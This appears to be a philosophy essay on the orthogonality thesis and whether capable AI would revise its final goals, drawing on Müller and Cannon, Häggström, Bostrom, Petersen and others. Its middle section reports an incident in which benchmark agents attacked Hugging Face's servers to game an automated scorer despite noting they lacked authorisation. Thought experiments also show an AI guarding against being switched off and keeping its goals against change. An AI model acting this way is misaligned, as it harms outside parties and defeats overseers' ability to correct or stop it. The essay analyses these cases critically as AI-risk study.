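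The example of the general illustrates wide and narrow frames well, but it counts against the paper's conclusion. The general gives up a subordinate goal (winning the battle) because it no longer serves a higher one (winning the war). She doesn't have to ask whether the war is just, and plenty of brilliant generals have fought for terrible causes. A foot soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners, however, has questioned his orders on ethical grounds without any of the general's overview. So widening the frame and questioning one's final goals seem to be separate abilities, and a person can have a lot of one and little of the other.

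For an expected-utility maximiser, the widening also has a principled stopping point. A fact is relevant to such an agent if taking it into account could change which action scores best. Suppose a Go agent wins 95% of the games it finishes, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off mid-game. If it just plays, it wins about 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95). If it secures its power supply first, the chance of a shutdown falls to 1%, but the distraction lowers its win rate in finished games to 94%. It then wins about 93% of the time (0.99 × 0.94). The off switch is therefore relevant to winning at Go, even though it is not part of the game.

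Suppose the agent learns that securing the power supply would frighten its operator. Unless the operator's fear affects the chance of winning, both totals and the agent's choice stay the same. As in the coin game, new facts change only the agent's probabilities. The thought that some goals are better than others could affect its choice only by changing its utility function, and the standard formula has no step for that.

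Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that writers on decision theory have neglected the possibility of updating utilities, since nothing in the formal theory forbids it. The theory does allow it, but that doesn't give an agent a reason to update its utilities. The agent would need a standard by which the new utilities were better, and the only standard in the formula is the old utilities.

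AIXI has enormous breadth and a fixed goal, so it looks like a theoretical counterexample to the claim that a wide frame brings goal revision. Readers raised it with the two philosophers in an online discussion of the paper. The paper acknowledges that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their rewards. One can take this to mean that AIXI isn't really a general intelligence, but it would still be extremely good at achieving its goal.

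Müller and Cannon have a stronger objection when they ask how a narrow system would get out of its frame. Omohundro's story reads as if enough skill at chess would turn into knowledge of power stations, and a program like AlphaGo gives no reason to expect this. Anyone who infers danger from superhuman performance at one game is making the mistake that Müller and Cannon describe, and needs to explain where the broader ability would come from. One possible source is the training used for language models. Developers train them from the start on text about almost everything, so their breadth doesn't have to develop out of skill at a single narrow task.

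### Which thoughts AlphaGo+++ could have

Müller and Cannon make their point about arbitrariness with an imaginary program, AlphaGo+++, a massively improved AlphaGo that maximises expected utility. They list fourteen thoughts. On the picture they are attacking, four of these are supposed to be accessible to the program:

- It could win by bribing its human opponent, with money from a bank robbery.
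- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances, so it should do that.

AlphaGo+++ is supposed to be unable to think the other ten thoughts. These include that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that AlphaGo+++ is responsible for its actions, that killing everyone has negative utility if all else is equal, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is very odd that a mind could plan a bank robbery yet be unable to think any of the ten.

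Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is *weakly* accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them and a superintelligence can consider anything that people can. But greater intelligence can remove strong accessibility. For example, as an agent gets smarter, it becomes less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that thought is false.

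Häggström argues that to an agent that wants only to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, its utility is zero, so the thought that it has negative utility is false. AlphaGo+++'s intelligence would therefore keep it from reaching that thought.

That last step is less convincing. A superintelligence would surely know that when people call a massacre bad, they don't mean that it loses Go games. If AlphaGo+++ says the massacre isn't bad, and means only that the massacre won't lose it any games, it isn't contradicting them. Häggström does better later in the paper, where he defines "negative utility" independently of the agent's goal, for example as a fall in the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. AlphaGo+++ could easily agree that killing everyone has negative utility in this sense and still have no reason to care.

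So an agent can consider a thought, accept it, and also be moved by it. The table applies these distinctions to a few of the listed thoughts, for an agent whose only final goal is to win at Go.

| Thought | Would the agent accept it? | Would it change what the agent does? |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot win if someone turns it off | Yes | Yes, it would guard against being turned off |
| World domination would suppress people and may make them suffer | Yes | Only if their resistance affects its chances |
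| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | Yes, since inconsistent goals would make it undo its own work | Possibly, in how it chooses its subgoals |
| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, all else being equal | Depends on what "better" means | No, because "all else being equal" excludes any effect on winning |
| Some things are more important than its winning at Go | Depends on whether there is a standard besides its own goal | Only if it cares about that standard |

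The program supposedly can't have the second and third of these thoughts, but a competent optimiser would need them. It could hardly take over the world without predicting how people would feel about it. Müller and Cannon mention a related concern, that superintelligent planning would seem to require understanding other agents, including their ethical reflections on goals. It probably would, but an agent can understand ethical views without being guided by them, as a successful con artist understands what her victims think is fair.

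Müller and Cannon say that the possibility of an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation would need a substantial defence, since philosophers in the tradition of Kant hold that really knowing what is right brings some motivation to do it. They also ask whether a superintelligent AI without motivation would even be a risk. But AlphaGo+++ would lack only *moral* motivation, and would still have plenty of motivation to win at Go. They add that anyone who accepts this possibility no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. If so, giving up the thesis would not undermine the conclusion that AI poses a risk.

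Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there were an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then obey. He doubts that such a morality exists but gives it some probability, and he concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

He also makes a broader claim, that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. His reply doesn't need this claim, and it is hard to know what would count against it. If wondering what is worth wanting serves the goal of finding out what is worth wanting, then even the deepest ethical reflection is instrumental. In that case, we can't infer anything about whether an AI will stick to Go from the fact that its intelligence is instrumental.

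### The argument with one notion of intelligence

It is possible to state the argument with a single notion, broad competence at achieving goals. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, which Müller and Cannon quote as an account of instrumental intelligence. But that definition already requires breadth, so at least one standard instrumental definition was never as narrow as a Go program. The argument would then go roughly like this:

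1. Developers may well build an AI that is much better than people at achieving goals across most domains.
2. People might be unable to control it.
3. It could have a final goal whose pursuit would be disastrous for people, and keep that goal long enough to act on it.
4. The chance that it would actually have such a goal is too large to ignore.
5. Therefore AI poses an existential risk.

No term in this version of the argument changes meaning partway through. The second premise is weaker than the original, which says that superintelligent AI *would* be out of control. In the discussion with readers, the two philosophers confirmed that they had meant "would" and accepted that the argument perhaps doesn't require it. They also explained their worry in a way that fits this version better, as a doubt about whether the same system could have a frame wide enough to be beyond control and still be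 capable of having any goal.

Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 3, which says that an agent can think widely enough to deal with off switches, money and politics without its final goal changing as a result. Müller and Cannon come close to allowing this. They suggest near the end of their paper that there may be a continuum of notions of intelligence, from the strictly instrumental through some widening of frames to unlimited consideration of goals, and that there may be technical ways to design a system for the middle of it. The restated argument requires a system somewhere in that middle, but the system need not keep its goal forever, because a change of goal after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

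The other premises need their own evidence. Premise 1 needs an account of where the breadth comes from. Premise 2 needs some reason to think competence would give a system power over people trying to stop the system from gaining it. Premise 4 needs facts about how developers train systems, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't supply.

So the charge of equivocation succeeds against the argument as Müller and Cannon wrote it down and fails against this version. Their own conclusion is modest enough to allow for that. They say that they could well be wrong somewhere, or that there could be another argument they haven't considered. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly, although they wouldn't call this superintelligence. (Whether a fairly narrow system could do that much harm is a different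 question.)

### The attack on Hugging Face

If Müller and Cannon are right that widening the frame naturally leads to questioning the goal, real systems should question their goals as they start to think outside their tasks. An incident in July 2026 is a reasonable but messy test of this.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, and the instructions made clear that other methods would not count. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the practice programs cannot be broken that way, which was unintentional. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

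Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it, and less to steal answers. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and the solutions or records were the main motive for about 30.

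The agents' frame had widened from a practice program to the scorer and then to an outside company's servers, but their aim seems to have remained getting the exercise marked as passed. This is much like AlphaGo+++ planning its bank robbery. The agents considered many unusual ways to get a pass, but this didn't lead them to consider whether a pass was worth getting by those means.

Wijk and colleagues also found strong evidence, from checking 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, that agents often stated in their reasoning that no one had intended what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators saw no case where an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. Some agents expressed ethical hesitation, but it very rarely limited what they did. In Häggström's terms, the thought that they lacked permission was strongly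 accessible to these agents, since they accepted it as true, but it mostly did not change what they did.

They were much worse at judging what was relevant, so the frame problem seems to persist even for systems that can break into a company. Within hours they had a general way to produce correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the systems could have just submitted the answers. Many also had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help, beyond the chance of finding something useful.

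The case is fairly good evidence that an AI system can widen its frame dramatically without revising its immediate aim, but poor evidence about final goals, because nobody knows what these agents' final goals were, or whether they had any. Passing may have been a means to something else. Training may also explain the behaviour, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

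The figures on motives are also rough. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the transcripts and did not have time to check the results carefully. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. An agent's written reasoning also may not fully record what caused its behaviour.

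Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that these agents were far from superintelligent, and that a more capable agent with more than a few days to think might well start to question its aims. The agents also did not escape human control in the sense of the original premise 1, since Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. The incident still counts against the idea that an agent cannot stably stop somewhere between thinking about its off switch and thinking about what is good.

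Some agents' behaviour doesn't fit neatly with either side. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes agents that deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. One would not expect this from an optimiser that wants only its own pass. Wijk and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own exercise, and then tried to put it off. Another agent pressed it to honour the commitment. After some hesitation, it wrote that "continuity and fairness says go" and decided to keep its word, although the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Müller and Cannon include the value of keeping a promise in their list of thoughts that a pure optimiser supposedly couldn't have,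 but something very like it seems to have moved this agent towards helping the others cheat.

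## Whether an agent that can question its goals would change them

The restated risk argument requires an agent that can think about ethics, politics and its own off switch, but still keeps a disastrous goal long enough to act on it. To rule out such an agent, a critic has to rule out all four possibilities that Müller and Cannon describe. A superintelligence's breadth already rules out one of them, an agent that cannot reflect on its goals.

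The possibility that an agent revises its goals but keeps acting as before is harder to dismiss. People sometimes conclude that they should live differently but don't. Häggström excludes this case by definition, but a machine that sincerely praised ecosystems while turning them into paperclips would be just as dangerous.

Häggström expects a superintelligence to think about its instrumental goals often, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. He is unsure whether it would also reflect on its final goals. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more. He admits that this is wild extrapolation, and that the answer may depend on how people design the system.

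That leaves the agent that reflects on its final goal and never revises it.

### Why the present goal usually wins

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to ask whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal.

1. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for what makes one goal better than another.
2. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is the number of paperclips.
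3. It predicts what would follow from each choice. If it keeps its goal, its future self makes, say, a trillion paperclips. If it switches, its future self looks after forests and makes none.
4. A trillion is more than none, so it keeps its goal.

In general, an agent with utility function U₁ adopts U₂ only if

E[U₁ | it adopts U₂] > E[U₁ | it keeps U₁]

where E[U₁ | …] is the value it expects on its present utility function. U₁ appears on both sides. The agent may know everything there is to know about ecosystems, and may even find them interesting, but U₂ never gets to do the judging.

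Bostrom thinks goal integrity, the preservation of an agent's final goals, is in a sense more fundamental than survival for software agents. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy shuts down if another carries on with the same goal. It loses much more if all the copies survive but their goal changes. This reasoning applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent will constantly change its subgoals as it learns.

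The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence that makes paperclips couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which did this was never a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal was something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". He later conceded that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the critic doubts. His answer also leaves open which of the two kinds of machine people are likely to build, which is what matters for the risk.

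Bostrom lists some exceptions to goal integrity. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might drop a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. It might also change its goals to get better treatment from other agents that can see them or care what they are.

### Offers worth a change of goal

In Häggström's example of the last exception, a stronger AI has the goal of preserving ecosystems and can read the paperclip maximiser's source code. It orders the maximiser to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden.

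Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. It goes through the same four steps as before but gets the opposite answer. Afterwards it really wants to preserve ecosystems, although nobody has given it a reason to think they matter.

Häggström notes that the example works if the agent follows either of the two classical theories, causal or evidential decision theory, but seems to fail if it follows functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. One motivation for functional decision theory is that it resists blackmail, roughly because nobody gains by threatening an agent that would predictably refuse.

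Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop many cases of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). They give three conditions that should hold in most of these cases: the agent expects that changing its utility function will lead to better results by the old one, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

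An AI might change its goals to make a promise credible. Suppose it wants Alice to play Nice and promises her a reward for doing so. Her playing Nice is worth 10 to the AI, and giving the reward lowers its utility by 2. Once she has played Nice, the AI gains nothing by giving the reward. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, so the AI gets 0. But if the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5, it will prefer to give the reward. Alice can see this and plays Nice, and the AI ends up with 8 by its original utility function.

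The other cases are less reassuring. When two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents would get nothing. An agent could also change its goals to make itself a poor target for blackmail or a more convincing blackmailer. In the strangest case, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make lots of green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of increasing the number of paperclips.

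A series of such changes can lead to an outcome that is terrible by the agent's original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to half paperclips and half thumbtacks. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their current goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, although it chose both changes freely. Miller and colleagues point out that a far-sighted agent would guard against this by accepting the first change only with a clause forbidding later changes that would be bad by its original goal. But such a clause would give the thumbtack maximiser less reason to trust its ally.

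Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in any given environment, from a weak version, on which there is some environment where the two can go together. Their cases count only against the strong version. They also say that orthogonality holds in full for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent around, because it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it. People who make the risk argument worry most about an AI in that position.

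The cases suggest that people might have some influence over an AI's goals before it becomes superintelligent. Miller and colleagues open with a story in which a paperclip maximiser, while it still fears its programmers, devotes a third of its utility function to their wishes and another third to the flourishing of humanity. It keeps those goals when it becomes superintelligent. This is probably the most hopeful case of goal revision in the paper, but it depends on people being able to tell a real change of goal from a fake one, and an AI would serve its old goal even better if it could fool them.

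### If the final goal is vague or has to be learned

Goal integrity depends on the agent having a final goal definite enough to judge by, and people often don't have one. Bostrom suggests that we let our goals drift partly because we don't know precisely what they are. He also describes people who willingly change their goals, like someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value that child for its own sake, without much caring about it yet. Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion. In his view, we lack clear insight into our final goals, if we have any, so we try out various aims until one suits us, while a paperclip maximiser has no such confusion about its goal.

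Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even the goal "maximise paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at once. If a paperclip must have some chance of clipping paper, the maximiser becomes less threatening, because it needs to leave some paper and people around. Designers can't settle all such questions in advance, and Bostrom agrees that a machine with complex goals will have to learn them.

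Petersen sees a puzzle here that he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen still lists the dilemma among the main philosophical problems for teaching values to machines.

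Petersen's solution is specificationism, the idea from ethics that we can reason about ends by making vague ones more precise. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we can say that he has found a better means to happiness, or that he has learned what his happiness consists of. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two. The standard for a good specification is overall coherence among one's goals and beliefs, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

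In Bostrom's preferred design for learning goals, the agent roughly does the following: it considers many possible utility functions, gives each a probability of being the right one, and maximises the average weighted by those probabilities. Suppose it can make either 1,000 microscopic clips or 700 usable ones, and thinks it 60% likely that microscopic clips count. The first plan is worth 600 on average and the second 700, so it makes usable clips. If it raised that probability to 80%, it would make microscopic clips instead. This agent changes what it pursues when it learns new facts, which the optimiser in the four steps never does.

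However, the agent also needs a criterion for which utility function is the right one, such as what its designers meant. It has no more reason to revise that criterion than a paperclip maximiser has to revise its goal, so goal integrity still applies, but to the criterion instead of the utility function. Whether this is good depends almost entirely on the criterion, and Petersen calls it a mystery how anyone would specify one.

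Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. His example of an agent that doesn't is Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who has the indifference to pain on future Tuesdays that Parfit described. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, and so considers hiring thugs to drag her there. For software that can split and copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the agent has to cooperate with its descendants too. By the same reasoning, Petersen says, it should see itself as carrying on the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers. Those designers are not sharply separate from other people either, so it should carry on everyone else's goals as well. In his view, making all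 those goals cohere is more or less what ethics is.

The step back to predecessors is the hardest to accept. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop may fully understand their hopes and still not want to run it. Petersen could reply that a machine still working out its goals has little else to guide it, but then the outcome depends on how it learns, which its designers again decide. He also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering.

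Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. For example, six independent claims that are each 82% likely have about a 30% chance of all being true. He also allows an exception for simple goals. If someone could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that were enough to get a superintelligence started, he says we would still be in serious trouble.

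### Whether moral beliefs can motivate

A more direct way to reject goal integrity is to claim that some beliefs motivate an agent whatever its current goals are. Hume held that a belief can motivate only in combination with a desire. But if the Kantian view that moral knowledge brings motivation is right, a paperclip maximiser that discovered the moral truth could be motivated by something other than paperclips.

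Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. People might also build an optimiser so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. *The domain of orthogonality* disputes this, arguing that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of goals and intelligence.

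Bostrom's second reply is a weak defence of the risk argument, because the agent in that argument has very broad competence. It would be strange if such an agent could out-argue any philosopher and yet miss the moral truth. His first reply is better. A stronger desire can outweigh a belief that gives *some* motivation, as when someone breaks a diet. So the critic has to claim that moral beliefs always outweigh competing desires, which is much more than many who side with Kant against Hume would claim.

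Häggström calls the full set of assumptions the Moral Realism Tall Order: that an objective morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and that the agent would then obey it. He notes that philosophers dispute all three.

Even if the Tall Order holds, it might not save us. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so we would all die. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure and people keep the Milky Way. A superintelligence that already obeyed the true morality would have no obvious reason to accept this.

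Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of considering which goals a self-revising agent could finally settle on. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on nearly any goal, and under the Tall Order, on only one. Between these extremes, there could be a few dozen such goals, some good for people and some dreadful, and safety work would then consist of starting an AI close to a good one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which also discusses Armstrong's work, makes the related point that a critic need not show that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals.

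### Deutsch and the critical rationalists

The physicist David Deutsch agrees with Karl Popper that scientists guess theories boldly and then test them, rather than deriving them from evidence. He takes a similar view of goals. In *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, The Decoder quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". Deutsch (2019) says in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that people should leave AGI free to make its own conjectures. He called AGIs people in his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, and described shackling their thinking as slavery.

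Followers of this philosophy, who call themselves critical rationalists, have turned it into an argument against AI risk. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a reply by a writer who calls himself Eli, gives a version that he says they mostly accepted. On this version, a truly general intelligence is creative, meaning it can come up with new explanations and criticise them. It can understand any idea that a computer can represent. Its goals are ideas like any others, so it can criticise them and will tend to improve them, much as people can overcome a fear of heights and learn to love skydiving. Holding such a mind to a fixed goal would mean breaking its creativity or enslaving it. It would be better to raise it as we raise children, with affection and moral argument.

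Eli agrees with much of this. He thinks that an AGI's goals would be ideas in its memory, that they would change, and that nobody should lock today's values into a machine. But he asks what criticism of a goal would appeal to. A medical student who wonders whether to become a doctor might think about his happiness, his income or the lives he could save, all of which he already cares about. If someone told him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, he would see that the reasoning was valid and ignore it.

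He can also question his interest in money, but only by appeal to something else he cares about, such as security. This questioning either ends in goals that he has for no further reason, or shows that his goals support one another in a circle. Eli argues that in both cases an agent's criticism starts from the goals it already has, and that agents that start with different goals can end up with different goals. Human morality draws on evolved reactions such as empathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, which an AI might lack.

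Eli's reply succeeds against the claim that creativity is enough. Being able to represent an idea is very different from adopting it. The critical rationalists' appeal to universal computation even counts against them, since a paperclip maximiser is presumably also a program that a computer could run. But the reply doesn't show that an agent with many goals would stay near its starting point. It might drop one goal because of the others, adopt a new one, and use that to criticise the rest, until none of the original goals was left. Eli says he isn't sure whether any consistent set-up would lead an agent to abandon all of its original goals. An agent with one goal has much less room to drift like this, so goal integrity is much stronger for the paperclip maximiser than for anything with a mind like ours.

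His evidence for stable goals is thin. He reports that in his workshops, asexual people generally would not take a pill that gave them a sex drive, and people with a high sex drive would not take one that removed it. But the worksheet asked them a different question, which was whether to press a button that would make everyone in the world asexual or one that would make everyone bisexual. A later section discusses better evidence, from how patients and animals keep or lose motivation. His guess that an AI would start with alien urges may also be wrong for systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing.

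The critical rationalists grant that an AGI could get stuck on bad ideas for a time, as people do, and that a powerful one could do a lot of damage before it abandoned them. They think this is not enough reason to expect doom. They are right, but the restated risk argument requires only that a goal last long enough to cause a catastrophe.

Eli also considers a community of AGIs that care only about understanding the universe. One critical rationalist had suggested that they would keep human civilisation going to learn about politics from it. Eli thinks they would be more likely to read our books, take control of the planet and run experiments on us. Curiosity is a more respectable goal than making paperclips, but an AGI that pursued it would not obviously be safer.

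### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that no argument could compel every mind to be good. But it argues that such a goal would not survive in a system that keeps improving itself and competing with others.

Part of the case is that an agent's goals can't be cleanly separated from its intelligence. The essay cites Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", which holds that advanced agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that change as they learn and values that stay fixed. An agent has to express its goal in some set of concepts, and learning can change those concepts. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then works out that there is no heaven. It can't just keep its goal, because the goal no longer refers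 to anything.

A defender could reply that people have used their intelligence to play chess, build cars and travel to the moon, none of which our ancestors had in mind, so it seems easy to give intelligence new goals. This is partly fair, but these may all be new ways of pursuing old aims such as status and curiosity. Taylor's point seems right for goals that depend on a mistaken picture of the world. It is less of a problem for a goal like making paperclips, because paperclips will still exist if our theories of physics change. It also gives no reason to expect that the new goal will be better for people.

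The essay, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, suggests that goals would shift towards valuing intelligence for its own sake. Intelligence is useful in almost any environment, so agents with that goal should outcompete agents that value something else. A paperclip maximiser has to keep translating "paperclip" into its latest theory of the world, and it has to resist changes that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips. The essay argues that this puts it at a competitive disadvantage. It also gives the example of people, whose evolved interest in exploring the next valley has grown into mapping the cosmic microwave background.

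A paperclip maximiser can put off making paperclips and put all its resources into getting smarter, just as its rival does. Suppose its goal still slows its growth slightly, so that its resources grow by 9.9% a round and the rival's by 10%. If they start with equal resources, the rival has only about 2.5 times as much after 1,000 rounds, but nearly 9,000 times as much after 10,000. Even a tiny handicap would eventually leave the maximiser far behind, but people could be dead long before then.

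The essay considers this objection in the case of an AI that wins early and then shuts down all competition. It replies that keeping power over a large part of the universe would be a hard intellectual problem, so the pressure to get smarter would never stop. That may be so, but selection works by some agents replacing others, and an AI without rivals has nobody to replace it. It would have a reason to become more intelligent to serve its goal of making paperclips, which is ordinary instrumental convergence.

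Miller and colleagues also predict that competition would change goals, but they expect a different result. If many AIs with the same technology were fighting for survival and could not agree to compete less, each could survive only by giving nearly all the weight in its utility function to influencing the others, for example by being a trustworthy ally or a frightening enemy. The survivors might end up with nearly identical goals, the ones that win contests, whether or not anyone would have chosen them.

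One commenter on the essay doubted that selection favours intelligence at all. The commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful, and suggested that simple programs that need few resources, replicate quickly and copy each other's methods might overwhelm a few very intelligent ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with us for control, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply works better for ants than for programs, which could adapt much faster.

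Another commenter reduced the thesis to the claim that extremely powerful intelligences won't have extremely dull goals, and said this has no implications for making AI safe. A third reader expected an AI able to reflect to value its own survival and soon put itself ahead of people in any conflict. The essay's author agreed, and said he was not arguing that peaceful coexistence was likely.

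## Whether a capable system needs human-like general intelligence

The restated risk argument starts from an AI that is much better than people at achieving goals across most domains. This is easily read as a prediction that machines will first become generally intelligent in the way humans are, and then go further. On that reading, people who think human-like intelligence is a long way off, or isn't a single thing, seem to have a reason to stop worrying. Whether that reason is good depends on how far different abilities go together and how many of them a system needs before it can do great harm.

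### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all minds on a single scale. The usual version places narrow AI, such as a chess program, below humans, AGI roughly level with them, and superintelligence above them. "Linear" refers to this ranking, not to the speed of progress. The idea of an intelligence explosion is also linear in this sense, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that rises rapidly.

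Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human level" is a poor reference point. It shifts, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. It also favours whatever our species is good at. People pick up languages easily, but they find abstract logic hard and have very little working memory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and point out that humans can do this in very few environments. In the deep sea or in mid-air, almost all our plans would fail immediately. A dolphin that blamed us for this would be about as unfair as a person who called a self-driving car stupid for failing at chess.

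"Human level" is also vague, because nobody knows how to add up different abilities. Suppose someone devises a formula, Model X, that weights every type of cognitive task and combines a system's results into one score. The formula could be sophisticated, and might give a low score to any system that is hopeless at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that whatever score a system gets from Model X, some other Model Y will be about as plausible and give a very different score. The table shows how this could happen with two invented systems.

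| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 95 | 70 |
| Judging research ideas | 60 | 65 |
| Understanding everyday scenes | 25 | 60 |
| **Model X:** coding counts for 60%, the others for 20% each | 74 | 67 |
| **Model Y:** coding counts for 20%, the others for 40% each | 53 | 64 |
| **Model Z:** only the lowest score counts | 25 | 60 |

A software company might prefer Model X and a maker of household robots might prefer Model Y, but neither preference shows which model is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't settle this either, because it is one of many ways to weight performance across environments.

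The order of real AI systems also changes with the task. The website Arena ranks AI models by asking people to vote between anonymous answers. In the last full week of November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in Arena's overall ranking and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth. In the ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), Fable came first and Gemini fourth. The gaps were larger than the margins of error, although Fable ran on different effort settings in the two rankings and votes measure what users like. Rankings meant to be general can also disagree with each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results into one score.

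However, the weights matter only if each system is better than the other at something. If System A beat System B at every task, Models X, Y and Z would all put it first. Bostrom's superintelligence beats us in practically every field, so his definition needs no single scale, just a long list of comparisons that nearly all favour the machine. (One still has to decide what to put on the list.)

So the disagreement with Bostrom is largely about what is likely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep outperforming AI in some areas for as long as its architecture differs from ours. That seems reasonable, but they don't show how many areas there would be, or whether those areas would matter in a conflict.

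They also say that a single score throws away a huge amount of information if abilities are only weakly correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the pattern the g factor captures. This pattern may not hold for machines, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### Savant systems and strange intelligence

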